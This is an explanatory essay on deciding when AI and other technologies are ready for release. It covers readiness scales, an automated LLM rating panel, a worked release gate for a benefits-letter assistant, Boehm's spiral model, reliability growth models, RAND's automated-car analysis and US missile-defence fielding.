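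Setting the minimum is the hard part. Browne and Bailey give no general figure and note that a 5 percent error rate may be tolerable in a system that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. They admit that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible and that formal oversight can become box-ticking. Human readiness is hard to establish early, because operators need to train on something close to the finished system. Browne and Bailey would let an urgently needed system through with a criterion only partly met if the shortfall is known and planned for.

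### Assigning a level automatically

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree. RAIL, which Vasquez and colleagues released in August 2026, replaces the experts with a panel of large language models that read a written description of a project. It uses a nine-level scale that combines the AI Watch levels, MLTRL and an older set of criteria for data and algorithms.

One model finds the most realistic conditions in which the project has demonstrably worked and proposes a level, ℓ. Six others look for one kind of weakness each: a vague specification, missing data, poor data quality, doubtful legality, missing expert knowledge or an inadequate algorithm. Each of the six returns a cap, c, which is 9 if it finds no weakness and 6 or 4 if it does, and it must quote the passage that justifies a lower cap. An ordinary program then calculates

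level = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, ρ),

where ρ is 7 for a system in a regulated field without certification and 9 otherwise. A last model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it. A project that works in a live pilot (ℓ = 7) but has unresolved legal problems with its data (c₄ = 4) therefore gets level 4, however impressive the pilot.

Vasquez and colleagues tried RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution, mostly in robotics and computer vision. All the classifiers used the same language model, Qwen3 32B. Because no expert had assigned levels to the theses, RAIL has no accuracy figure.

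| Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Classical scale, one model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| AI Watch levels, one model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Combined scale, one model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Combined scale, RAIL panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Using the AI Watch levels, a single model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which means a prototype working in its real environment. Student projects rarely get that far, so these scores are probably too high. One of the six, for example, had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The panel and a single model using the same combined scale disagreed on only two theses. In one of them, about detecting tomatoes, the panel found a sentence stating that the validation images were unbalanced, which the single model had missed. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single model.

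Lower scores are not necessarily correct, even if they look more plausible for student work. A program that always answered "5" would have matched RAIL exactly on six of the ten theses and come within one level on nine. Vasquez and colleagues do cite one automatic tool that was compared with experts, a chatbot by Betancourt and colleagues for the classical scale. The chatbot matched the experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and was one level off on another three.

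RAIL also treats missing information as neutral, so a description that never mentions data protection doesn't have its rating capped for the omission. This is sensible for sorting many summaries that are often incomplete. At a release gate, however, it would reward a supplier for omitting bad news, so the people in charge should treat missing evidence as a failure.

### A gate for the benefits assistant

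Suppose the twelve clerks have finished their twenty-day pilot of the benefits assistant, and the ministry wants to extend the assistant to all 3,000 clerks. Past audits found that clerks writing without it misstated an amount or a deadline in one of every 1,000 letters. The office wants to do at least as well with the assistant. These figures are invented, but a real gate would need equally specific ones.

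The first criterion comes from *A Responsible AI Readiness Framework for Digital Self-Management Platforms*, which describes a "Gate 0" where a team asks whether AI offers enough beyond simple written rules to be worth using. If it doesn't, keeping the simpler system counts as a responsible outcome. The other criteria adapt ideas from MLTRL and from Browne and Bailey.

| Criterion | Evidence | Threshold |
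|---|---|---|
| Added value | Time per letter, compared with clerks using fixed templates | At least 20 percent faster |
| Accuracy | Specialists re-check 1,000 random drafts as the assistant wrote them | At most 4 misstate an amount or deadline |
| Difficult letters | Specialists re-check 300 drafts each for handwriting, bad scans and recently changed rules | At most 6 errors in any group |
| Privacy | Outside testers make 500 attempts to extract another claimant's details | None succeeds |
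| Clerks' attention | Supervisors plant one wrong amount or deadline in each of 200 drafts and stop any that clerks miss before posting | Clerks correct at least 190 |
| Monitoring and rollback | The supplier introduces a faulty version in an unannounced drill, with its letters held back | Staff notice within a day and restore the old version within an hour |

The limit is set at four errors so that an assistant that makes errors in 1 percent of drafts is unlikely to pass by luck. A sample of 1,000 of its drafts would contain about ten errors on average, and four or fewer only about 3 percent of the time. The office tests difficult letters separately because most letters are typed, and good results on those could hide poor results on the rest.

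The head of service makes the decision, and the data protection officer can veto it. The supplier presents its evidence but has no vote. An approval covers one version of the assistant and the kinds of letters in the pilot, so a substantial update needs a new decision.

Now suppose the assistant is mature by most technical standards. Clerks work 25 percent faster, specialists find only two errors in 1,000 drafts, the difficult letters pass, no private details leak and the drill goes smoothly. The assistant still fails the gate because the clerks, who have learned to trust the drafts, correct only 120 of the 200 planted errors.

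These results don't establish that fewer wrong letters would go out with the assistant, though the supplier might argue that they do. At the measured rates, with two wrong drafts per 1,000 and clerks missing 40 percent of them, 0.8 wrong letters per 1,000 would go out, compared with one per 1,000 without the assistant. But two errors in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of about six per 1,000, which would mean 2.4 wrong letters per 1,000. The planted errors were also about ten times as common as the assistant's own, and clerks may be even less alert when errors are rarer.

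The bigger danger is concept drift. Suppose a benefit rule changes and makes 5 percent of drafts wrong. At 120,000 drafts a day, that is 6,000 errors. Clerks who catch 95 percent of them would let 300 through, while clerks who catch 60 percent would let 2,400 through. The office relies on clerks to catch errors when the assistant stops being accurate, so the assistant's accuracy during the pilot can't make up for their inattention.

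The office therefore keeps the pilot at twelve clerks and changes how they work. It might make clerks enter the deadline themselves before they can see the draft, and then repeat the test with new planted errors. More tests of the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

Requiring a pass on every criterion means that a minor shortfall can block a release. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* applies the same rule to hospitals, where one failing domain out of seven caps the level. If the benefits assistant made clerks 19 percent faster instead of the required 20, the rule would stop its release, just as it would for a privacy leak. The office should therefore have few criteria, each important enough to justify stopping the release on its own.

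### Do the scores predict failures?

No study seems to have scored AI systems before release and then checked whether the high-scoring ones failed less often. Lavin and colleagues call MLTRL "industry-hardened", but their evidence is a set of projects described by people who worked on them. The healthcare scale comes from a systematic review of studies that its designers describe as conceptual frameworks, not empirical clinical studies. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* proposes eleven domains for hospitals and other trial sites, and presents them as an aid to implementation, not a validated instrument. The scales are useful as checklists, and many of the items are sensible whether or not the total score predicts anything. An insurer or regulator would need better evidence before relying on a readiness level as a measure of risk.

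A proper test of a readiness scale would have independent assessors score many systems before release, using one fixed version of the scale. Researchers would then count harmful failures per use over the following year and compare systems that do similar work. They would have to record every retraining, since a later failure might come from a retrained model that nobody had scored. A strict release gate would also limit the comparison, because systems that fail it never reach users and so have no failure record. GAO could compare mature and immature weapon programmes only because the Pentagon had let many immature ones proceed.

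## Spiral development, building and fielding in risk-driven cycles

Boehm designed the spiral model to help a team decide what to do next and how long to keep doing it, which a readiness level does not settle. The team makes both decisions by looking at the remaining risks. If the main risk is that users will dislike the screens, the team should build a rough version and show it to them. If two components might misread each other's data, the team should specify the connection between them precisely before writing any code.

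### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the benefits office wants its assistant to draft replies to disability appeals as well as routine letters. The team begins the cycle by setting objectives and constraints. The drafts must state the grounds and deadlines for an appeal correctly, medical records must stay on the office's own servers, and the office has £150,000 to spend. The team then lists alternatives. It could give the existing model new instructions, train a separate model on past appeals, or have the assistant summarise each letter while a clerk writes the reply. It should also consider options without software, such as training more clerks.

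Next, the team compares the alternatives with the objectives and looks for anything too uncertain to decide. Here, it does not know whether the existing model can apply the appeal rules. Boehm suggests several ways to reduce such a risk, including prototypes, simulations, benchmarks and questionnaires. The team might run the model on 300 old appeals and have specialists mark the drafts.

The results determine what the team builds. If the drafts are accurate but clerks find them hard to check, the largest remaining risk is in the screens, and the team builds a more detailed prototype. If the main worry is the connection to the medical records, the team writes a specification and proceeds in the conventional order. The team checks its work, and then everyone with a major stake in the system reviews it, along with the plan, staff and money for the next cycle. They either commit to that cycle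 or stop. Boehm treats the project as a test of the hypothesis that software would improve some piece of work. The team should stop if the hypothesis fails, for instance because somebody else has begun selling a better product.

His main example is a set of programming tools built at TRW, the defence contractor where he worked. The first cycle took about two person-months, and its goal was only to "significantly increase" productivity. That was enough to reject a single shared computer, because TRW's projects had different security classifications. The second cycle took 12 person-months and had a specific target, to double productivity in five years for $10,000 a person.

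Boehm reports that every project that fully adopted the tools raised its productivity by at least half, and that most doubled it. However, he measured these gains against a cost model's predictions, not against similar projects working the old way. The team also underestimated the risk of building the tools to run on Unix. Many projects did not accept that operating system, so fewer used the tools than TRW had expected.

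### Choosing between two tests

Boehm measures a risk by its exposure:

risk exposure = probability of loss × size of loss.

A 10 percent chance of losing £3 million is an exposure of £300,000. To compare ways of reducing risks, a team can calculate risk-reduction leverage:

leverage = (exposure before − exposure after) ÷ cost of the reduction.

Suppose the office is considering two tests and would fix whatever problems they revealed. The figures are invented.

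| | Specialists mark 300 drafts | Outsiders try to extract medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | £500,000, from mishandled appeals | £3 million, from a leak |
| Probability before the test | 40% | 10% |
| Probability after test and fixes | 10% | 4% |
| Exposure before | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| Exposure after | £50,000 | £120,000 |
| Cost | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| Leverage | 7.5 | 3 |

The office should mark the drafts first, because each pound spent on marking removes £7.50 of exposure, compared with £3 for the attack test. This holds even though the leak is the larger risk and the attack test removes slightly more exposure in total. Both tests are worth much more than they cost, so the office should also run the attack test before it lets the assistant handle real appeals.

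This ranking depends on guesses. If the chance of a leak were 30 percent and the attack test cut it to 12 percent, the test's leverage would be 9 and the order would reverse. The office has little basis for choosing between 10 and 30 percent when nobody has yet tried the attack. Exposure is also the same for a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million, even if the office could recover only from the smaller loss.

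In his 2000 report, Boehm uses exposure to decide how long to test before release. More testing reduces the expected loss from defects but increases the expected loss from reaching the market late, and the best time to stop is when their sum is smallest. That point comes much earlier for an internet company than for a nuclear power plant. In his example, both losses are to the developer's profit. An AI developer that used the calculation unchanged would count harm to the public only to the extent that it reduced profits.

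### Six invariants and their look-alikes

People had also begun to call other cyclic processes spirals, so Boehm's 2000 report lists six features, called invariants, that every true spiral has. It also describes "hazardous spiral look-alikes", which are cyclic but lack at least one invariant.

| Invariant | Look-alike |
|---|---|
| Work out requirements, plans, design and key code together | A series of small projects that each fix their requirements first, despite serious technical or user-interface risks |
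| In every cycle, consider objectives, constraints, alternatives and risks, then review and commit | Cycles that leave out users, developers or maintainers |
| Let risk determine the effort spent on each activity | Repeated releases that ignore risks such as growing demand, or an impeccable plan with no commitment to managing the risks it identifies |
| Let risk determine the level of detail | Complete specifications for screens or bought-in components |
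| Use three anchor milestones | Repeated releases without a design that can support later versions |
| Attend to the whole system throughout its life | Design methods that cover the program's logic but not its cost, performance or operation |

A TRW contract from the early 1980s illustrates the first invariant. TRW and a government customer agreed that an information system must respond in under one second. After the requirements had reached two thousand pages, engineers found that meeting this limit would take more than 25 computers and nearly $100 million. The two sides tested a prototype only after that, and it showed that a response time of four seconds would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A system with that response time would cost $30 million.

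The sixth invariant matters because a team can manage its software risks well and still build the wrong thing. *Scientific American* wanted to reduce the costs, errors and delays in processing its subscriptions. A software firm automated the part that suited a computer and left the clerical work, which had caused most of the problems. All three increased. Boehm thinks the result would have been the same if the firm had developed that software in risk-driven cycles.

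### Milestones before fielding

Boehm's three anchor milestones mark successively larger commitments, which he compares to getting engaged, getting married and having a first child. At the *life cycle objectives* milestone, the stakeholders agree that at least one design is feasible and makes business sense. At *life cycle architecture*, they choose a single design, and the team must have resolved every major risk or have an acceptable plan to manage it. Large projects then take on many more staff, and Boehm warns that many projects have met disaster by continuing without addressing major risks. At *initial operational capability*, the stakeholders commit to running the system, once the software, the site and the users are ready.

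At the first two milestones, reviewers ask whether a system built to the proposed design would do its job within the budget and schedule. If it wouldn't, the team has to rework the proposal. The third milestone is the first time users encounter a functioning system, so it can serve as a release gate.

A team can therefore complete many cycles without fielding anything. Early cycles may produce only surveys, documents and prototypes. Boehm compares funding a spiral to playing stud poker, where a player pays a little to see each card and can fold without losing much if the hand is poor. The benefits office could spend several cycles testing the assistant on old appeals and send claimants no letters drafted by it until the last milestone.

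### Spirals in US defence policy

In 2000 the Department of Defense made *evolutionary acquisition* its preferred strategy. Programmes were to field a useful first version using proven technology and add capabilities in later versions. *From Amorphous to Defined* (Dillard and Ford, 2007), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the confusion over terms that followed. In May 2003 the department distinguished two forms of the strategy, *incremental* development and *spiral* development, which it preferred. In incremental development, the department knows the final requirements at the start and meets them over several versions. In spiral development, it knows what capability it wants but not the final requirements, which depend on feedback from users and on how the technology matures.

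Congress also defined a spiral programme in law, requiring it to develop prototypes fit for fielding in each phase and to meet measurable exit criteria before moving into acquisition. These defence definitions are narrower than Boehm's because they require several releases. His model is a method for choosing the next step, and it allows a team to specify everything in advance and release once if it already knows its requirements and they carry little risk.

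To study the risks of this policy, Dillard and Ford built a computer simulation based on the development of Javelin, an anti-tank missile. They compared a project that developed everything in one step with one that divided the same work into three overlapping blocks.

| Simulated result | One step | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement satisfied | Week 470 | Week 397 |
| Last requirement satisfied | Week 518 | Week 762 |
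| Requirements satisfied by week 518 | 91% | 18% |
| Development cost | $719 million | $1,555 million |

Users received the first capabilities about 17 months earlier but waited almost five years longer for the last ones. Each block needed its own reviews, contracts and start-up work, and blocks that ran at the same time competed for managers.

Dillard and Ford stress that the values are relative and not predictions. The cost penalty also varied widely between simulations. In one that kept closer to the real Javelin project, dividing the work raised the cost by only a third, from $704 million to $939 million. More importantly, both simulated projects had to deliver the same requirements, so the comparison measures the cost of postponing known work. It leaves out the main benefit of a spiral, which is finding out that a requirement is wrong. Finding this out about the one-second response time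 saved about $70 million.

Releasing a product in a series of versions also creates risks after release. When the Army changed how it produced the ATACMS missile, the change caused failures, and the Army had to refit missiles it had already built. Dillard and Ford recommend making someone accountable for tracking exactly what each version contains. They think spirals suit products that are easy to change, need little maintenance and are useful even when incomplete. They are more doubtful about products that could endanger their users or that have all-or-nothing requirements. A hosted AI assistant is easy to change, but some of its requirements are all-or-nothing. The benefits office could accept a first version that handles only half of all appeals, but that version would still have to protect every claimant's medical records.

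*Using Spiral Development to Reduce Acquisition Cycle Times* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2008) takes a more favourable view. Its best example is the Predator drone, which the military kept improving while crews found new uses for it in combat. However, deferring a requirement saves money only if managers can also refuse new ones. Global Hawk, another drone, started well, but the Air Force kept adding requirements without holding to its cost targets, and the aircraft became much larger and more expensive.

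### The minimum viable product

GAO now wants the department to apply iterative development to all weapons. Its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) bases this advice on the practices of leading companies, which aim first for a minimum viable product, the smallest version worth having. The companies work in three overlapping cycles: modeling the design, validating it with prototypes, and producing and delivering it. At least every six months, they reassess users' needs, the schedule, and the product's definition and value to the company. They drop failing ideas early and hold back most of the money until they have validated a design for the minimum viable product. GAO chose companies it considered leaders, so its work can't show how often other companies iterate in the same way and fail.

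The Army's augmented-reality headset, IVAS, shows that building successive versions is not enough. The Army produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions without first having a version worth fielding. Those units do not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. After three acquisition efforts since 2018, the Army has no operational headset.

Few programmes follow GAO's advice. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) found that the military departments had fully included iterative development only in their policies for software programmes. Some officials thought it did not apply to their programmes or was not feasible. In June 2025 GAO reported that few programmes planned a minimum viable product. According to a summary of GAO's 2026 assessment in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, one of 19 major programmes and four of 23 fast-track programmes had fully adopted the practice.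 The defence secretary ordered an overhaul of the acquisition system in November 2025 to speed up delivery, but GAO says the department has not yet fully adopted the companies' practices.

A minimum viable product must be useful, but it can still be unsafe. Customers may see the value of a chatbot long before its developer can detect abuse or withdraw a faulty version. An AI developer that takes this approach should include filters, monitoring and rollback in the minimum product, even if no customer asks for them.

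### Readiness levels inside a spiral

A readiness level can determine which technologies may enter the next cycle, and that cycle can produce the evidence a technology needs to reach a higher level. Suppose the office wants to use a program that extracts findings from doctors' reports, but the program has reached only level 4. The office leaves it out of the first version for disability appeals and has clerks enter the findings by hand.

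While clerks use that version, the supplier runs the program in shadow mode on incoming reports, and specialists compare its output with the clerks' entries. Good results would support level 5, since the program would have worked in a relevant environment. The supplier could then test a prototype of the whole assistant with the program connected, which could bring the program to level 6. If the office's gate requires level 6, the program could then enter the next version. Bad results would not affect the version in use.

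Boehm's and GAO's recommendations for immature technology are largely compatible, although they seem to conflict. Boehm suggests building a prototype of it in an early cycle, while GAO wants fast-track programmes to keep it separate. Boehm's early cycles come before the architecture milestone, when the project has not yet committed most of its staff and money, and GAO's rule protects the work that follows that commitment. Neither approach makes the technology mature faster. Dillard and Ford point out that a programme may spend more time on it before the official start, and that the technology could be out of date by the time production begins.

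### AI releases that only look like spirals

Iterative deployment resembles spiral development because both can produce a series of released versions. It counts as spiral development only if the developer decides what to do between versions based on risk.

Many AI products improve through frequent updates guided by user ratings. Boehm criticises a similar plan, to "throw together a prototype and evolve it until the users are satisfied". Ratings can show that people dislike an assistant's tone, but they won't reveal a privacy leak that nobody has noticed. A developer that relies on ratings alone breaks the third invariant, because it puts its effort into whatever users complain about.

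Testing for dangerous capabilities fits the third invariant when a developer tests most thoroughly where the possible harm is greatest. It fits the second only if a bad result can change or stop the release. OpenAI's stated policy of evaluating models against clear criteria before deployment would qualify if the company applies it to every release.

Staged access can work like the anchor milestones, since giving access to a larger group is a larger commitment. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, with the weights last. This is consistent with a spiral if a bad finding at one stage could have prevented the next. A developer that publishes weights with no plan for delivering fixes to users breaks the fifth invariant, because it has not prepared for later versions.

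The second invariant also raises the question of whom to consult. Boehm includes the general public among a system's possible stakeholders. Claimants never use the benefits assistant, but they have the most to lose from a wrong letter, and a review limited to clerks and the supplier leaves them out. Similarly, a developer that tests only its model neglects the sixth invariant. The benefits office's test with planted errors satisfies that invariant because the test measures how well the clerks and the assistant work together.

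Even a process with all six invariants depends on people recognising the important risks. Boehm warned in 1988 that an inexperienced team might describe in great detail the parts it understands and say little about the difficult ones. The project would then give an "illusion of progress" while heading for disaster. An AI developer could make the same mistake if each release reduced the errors it already measures, but nobody examined a new ability that its tests do not cover.

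## Releasing an imperfect version now or a better one later

A team that builds in cycles still has to decide which cycle should end in a release. Another round of testing would improve the product, but in the meantime people who could have used it go without, and the team learns nothing from them. Boehm weighed this choice by its effect on the developer's profits. The same kind of calculation can include everyone the release affects.

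### What one use is worth

Suppose an AI assistant saves its user $2 worth of time per use and makes a harmful mistake once in every 1,000 uses. On average,

value of a use = benefit − (failure rate × harm per failure).

If two AI assistants each provide $2 of benefit per use and fail once in 1,000 uses, the harm per failure determines whether each is worth using. If the first does $500 of harm per failure, its failures cost an average of 50 cents a use, leaving a net gain of $1.50. If the second does $5,000 of harm per failure, its failures cost an average of $5 a use, leaving a net loss of $3. Over a million uses, the first does $1.5 million of net good and the second does $3 million of net damage. The second is worth using only once its failure rate drops below $2 ÷ $5,000, or one in 2,500.

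Early release also has effects that don't belong to any single use:

gain from releasing now = (uses during the wait × value of a use) + value of what the developer learns − cost of retrofits − cost of dependence.

A retrofit, which changes copies that people already have, costs little for a hosted model and a great deal for a missile. Dependence means that users arrange their work around the first version, which makes a poor design expensive to replace. For instance, a customer might write software to handle an assistant's odd date format, and that software would break when the developer corrected the format.

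Learning can justify a release that loses money at first. Suppose the assistant whose failures each do $5,000 of harm is released now and loses $3 million over its first million uses. Because of what the developer learns, the next version fails once in 5,000 uses instead of once in 2,500. Over the following ten million uses, that prevents 2,000 failures and $10 million of harm, so the early release comes out $7 million ahead, not counting retrofits and dependence. But the developer might have learned nearly as much from 100,000 uses, at a loss of only $300,000. Learning is therefore a better argument for a small early release than for a large one.

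The harm per failure is usually the hardest number to estimate. A few terrible failures can outweigh thousands of trivial ones, and an average dollar figure is of little use when the harm is irreversible.

### How fast failures fall

The failure rate should fall as the developer finds and removes faults. Engineers call this reliability growth. The mathematics goes back to 1964, when an engineer named Duane plotted total failures against total test time for aircraft accessories, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Crow turned this pattern into a statistical model in 1974. The Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it, and the Crow-AMSAA model became the standard for US weapons.

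In this model, the expected number of failures after an amount of use t is

N(t) = λt^β,

and the failure rate at that point is

λβt^(β−1).

Here λ is the expected number of failures in the first unit of use, and β is the slope of Duane's line. If β is 1, the failure rate stays constant. If fixes work, β is below 1 and the rate falls. A β above 1 means the system is getting worse.

Take λ = 10 and β = 0.5, and measure t in thousands of uses.

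| Uses so far | Failures so far | Current failures per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 316 | 0.16 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Common faults tend to appear first, and removing them greatly reduces the failure rate. The remaining faults are rarer, so on this curve each further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much use. Over the first 100,000 uses, the average is one failure per 1,000, but the current rate is half that, so the lifetime average understates the latest version's reliability.

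Suppose a developer releases an assistant that follows this curve from its first use. If each failure does $5,000 of harm, new uses lose money on average until about the 156,000th, when the failure rate drops below one in 2,500. By then the assistant has failed 125 times and the net loss has reached $312,500. Total benefits don't equal total harm until 625,000 uses and 250 failures. If each failure does $500 of harm, the release breaks even after 6,250 uses, so ten times the harm per failure requires a hundred times as many uses to break even.

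Use alone doesn't produce this improvement. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapon programmes, distinguishes fixes from repairs, which leave the failure rate unchanged. A clerk in the benefits office who corrects a wrong deadline in a draft is making a repair, because the assistant will keep making the mistake until the supplier changes something.

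Fixes also have a limit, because a team will leave some faults alone on grounds of cost, and some fixes only partly work. Let m be the share of the initial failure rate that the team is willing to address, and d the average share of those failures that a fix removes. Rearranging the handbook's formula, the failure rate can't fall below

initial rate × (1 − m × d).

With m = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the floor is 28 percent of the initial failure rate. An assistant that starts at 5 failures per 1,000 uses would never get below 1.4 per 1,000, even after the team had found every fault it was willing to fix. Early use therefore could not bring it down to 0.4 per 1,000 (one in 2,500), the rate at which a $5,000 failure becomes tolerable.

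The Crow-AMSAA curve has no such floor, which is one reason not to extend it far beyond the data. The National Research Council's panel opposed using growth models for forecasts without thorough validation. It expected that validation would usually show that the models fail to predict reliability beyond the very near future. A developer can use the curve to describe how a system has improved so far, but needs other support to promise that the next million uses will bring the failure rate down to a safe level.

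### When the developer retrains the model

Growth models generally assume that the fixes are the only change between one test and the next. The National Research Council gives the example of engineers who test a system in the cold, fix the faults they find, and then test it in the heat. Reliability may appear to fall, although the system has fewer faults than before.

Retraining an AI model can violate the assumption more thoroughly, since it can change much more than the fault the developer wanted to correct. People also give a more capable model harder work, so its uses may change too.

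Suppose the developer retrains the assistant in the table after 100,000 uses. On the old curve, the next 10,000 uses would bring about five failures. The new model has faults of its own and fails 30 times. The failure rate is now six times what the team expects, but the running total is 130 instead of 105, which would look like a small bump on Duane's logarithmic chart.

The handbook sets rules for when old data still count. It treats a system as a new configuration after one significant design change, or after enough small ones to make its failure rate obviously different. Engineers may start a new growth curve only if the test conditions introduce a new set of failures or the engineering effort is in effect a new programme. By these rules, adding a phrase to a filter would usually continue the old curve, while switching to a different underlying model would look like a new programme. Ordinary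 retraining falls somewhere in between, and the developer can't know where until it has seen the new model's failures.

It is safer to count failures separately for each version and combine the records only if the versions turn out to behave alike. This is hard for a developer that retrains every month, because each version starts with no record and may be replaced before it builds one.

### Automated cars and the cost of waiting

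*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how waiting for safer automated cars would affect the number of road deaths. It compares allowing their sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions that Kalra and Groves explored. At best it led to about the same number of deaths, and at worst to more than half a million more.

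RAND examined 500 futures for *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which describes two of them. Early release saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

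Slightly safer automated cars would save few lives at first. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated cars that were 10 percent safer had covered 1 percent of the miles, they would have prevented about 37 of those deaths. If they were 90 percent safer and covered 80 percent of the miles, they would prevent more than 26,000 a year. Nearly all the lives saved in the table therefore depend on later improvement and adoption.

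Learning on the road seems to explain only part of the gap between the two scenarios. The cars that are held back become nearly perfect at most five years later than the cars released early. But they go on sale 20 years after the others, and people replace their cars slowly, so for decades fewer of them are on the road.

The results also depend on the modellers' assumptions. Users of the model described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) supply their own figures for how quickly people will adopt automated cars and how quickly the cars will improve, and the model estimates the deaths that would follow. The finding that waiting never saves lives in the long run therefore holds for the range of assumptions that Kalra and Groves chose. They concede that waiting might do equally well if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they consider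 this implausible. Someone who expects developers to learn most of what they need from simulation and small test fleets would estimate far fewer additional deaths from waiting.

Neither policy allows the sale of a car that is more dangerous than the average driver, so the report doesn't support releasing one in the hope that it will improve. Both policies also require someone to establish how safe a car is before it is sold. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to do this, and companies have since tried comparing crash rates over millions of miles. In April 2024 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, warned policymakers not to assume that fully automated cars will reduce deaths and injuries, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars*. The model also leaves out hacking, as Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars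 Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* points out. An attacker who found a flaw in widely used software might cause many crashes at once, whereas the effect of a human driver's mistake is usually limited to one.

Kalra does not recommend releasing automated cars as early as possible, because a crash by even a relatively safe one could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry. She thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, while she worked on the report. RAND discloses this and says it did not influence the peer-reviewed results.

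The argument transfers only partly to AI assistants. Cars take decades to spread, but a hosted model can reach most of its users within days, so delaying it by a year loses only roughly a year of its benefits. A serious fault would spread just as quickly. Automated cars also replace human driving, which already kills tens of thousands of people a year, so even a mediocre one could do good. An assistant that saves people time may have no comparable harm to reduce, in which case any harm it causes is additional.

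### The 85 percent solution

The Pentagon has used a similar argument for weapons. In November 2025, as part of the overhaul of its acquisition system, it called for an "85% solution", arguing that soldiers are better off with most of a capability now than with all of it years later. In January 2026 it applied the same preference for speed to AI and set a goal of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release.

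Whether 85 percent is enough depends on what the missing 15 percent is. A drone with 85 percent of its planned range can still do useful work on shorter flights, but one that correctly identifies 85 percent of its targets may be worse than having no drone. GAO's concept of a minimum viable product avoids this ambiguity because the first version must be worth having on its own.

One good reason for the 30-day aim is that developers replace their models so often that a year-long review might deliver one that is already out of date, perhaps to soldiers whose opponents have the newest. Heavy public use also tests a model in the first month after release, but most of that use is office work, schoolwork and programming. It reveals little about how the model would interpret intelligence reports, and failures are reported to the developer rather than the Pentagon.

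Replacing the model so often also restarts the growth curve. Suppose a unit has used one model for six months, learned where it goes wrong and adjusted its procedures. The next model may do better on average but still make mistakes the unit has not learned to expect. The department could meet its deadline and limit the damage by using each new model first for work where a failure would do little harm, such as summarising public documents, while keeping the older model for the rest.

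### Missile defence on a deadline

The National Research Council notes that the US military often fields systems before they have proved reliable enough, because the need seems urgent. Missile defence is an expensive example. In December 2002 President George W. Bush directed the Department of Defense to begin fielding a defence against ballistic missiles in 2004. The Missile Defense Agency had planned to build the system in successive blocks, a form of spiral development, and to prove each technology before integrating it.

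GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) praised that plan but warned that the agency was already departing from it to meet the deadline. Some components were immature. The agency had not flight-tested its booster rockets in the configurations it intended to field in September 2004. Its flight tests of the whole system had used surrogate and prototype parts under undemanding conditions, and it had no plans for a flight test of the upgraded Alaskan radar that would track incoming missiles.

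The agency met the deadline and began placing interceptors in silos in 2004. Each interceptor consists of a booster and a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into an enemy warhead above the atmosphere. In 2006 GAO reported that the agency had fielded its first block faster than planned, but with ten fewer interceptors than promised and at about $1 billion over the cost goal of $6.7 billion. The agency could not estimate how well the block would perform, because it had not successfully tested the ground-based system from end to end with hardware representative of what it was producing.

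In 2004 the agency also approved production of an improved kill vehicle, before it had finished developing the first one or flight-tested the new parts. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012), the agency received 12 interceptors with the new vehicle, and both of its attempts to hit a target with one failed, in January and December 2010. The January attempt failed because someone had left out a lockwire during manufacture, and the December attempt failed because of a design fault in the unit that senses the vehicle's motion.

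The tests used up two of the 12 interceptors. A programme official expected the other ten to need retrofits at about $18 million each, or $180 million in all. The agency was already refurbishing the older interceptors, at $14 million to $24 million each, and had found new problems in the process. The cost of flight-testing the new version to confirm that it worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion.

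| Cost of confirming the new version, as of February 2012 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| First intercept test (failed) | 236 |
| Second intercept test (failed) | 240 |
| Planned flight without an intercept | 141 |
| Planned third intercept test | 269 |
| Review of the failure | 91 |
| Total | 976 |

(The items come to 977, presumably because of rounding.)

GAO is only partly convincing when it attributes this increase to concurrency, its term for overlapping development with production. A slower programme would also have had to pay for a flight test, and might have failed it too, because ground tests could not reproduce the conditions that exposed the design fault. The retrofits are better evidence against early production, since the agency would not have had ten faulty interceptors to rebuild if it had waited for a successful test. Haste may also have contributed to the faults. According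 to GAO's 2006 report, the agency's own audits found unclear requirements and poorly controlled design changes in the interceptor programme.

The agency also learned much less from early fielding than a developer would learn from releasing an AI assistant early. People use an assistant every day, but an interceptor sits in a silo until somebody attacks, so fielding it shows how the hardware ages but not whether it can hit a warhead. Only flight tests could show that, and the agency could have run them before fielding any interceptors. Fielding even made it harder to learn from the tests, because continual design changes left several configurations in service, and results from one did not necessarily apply to another.

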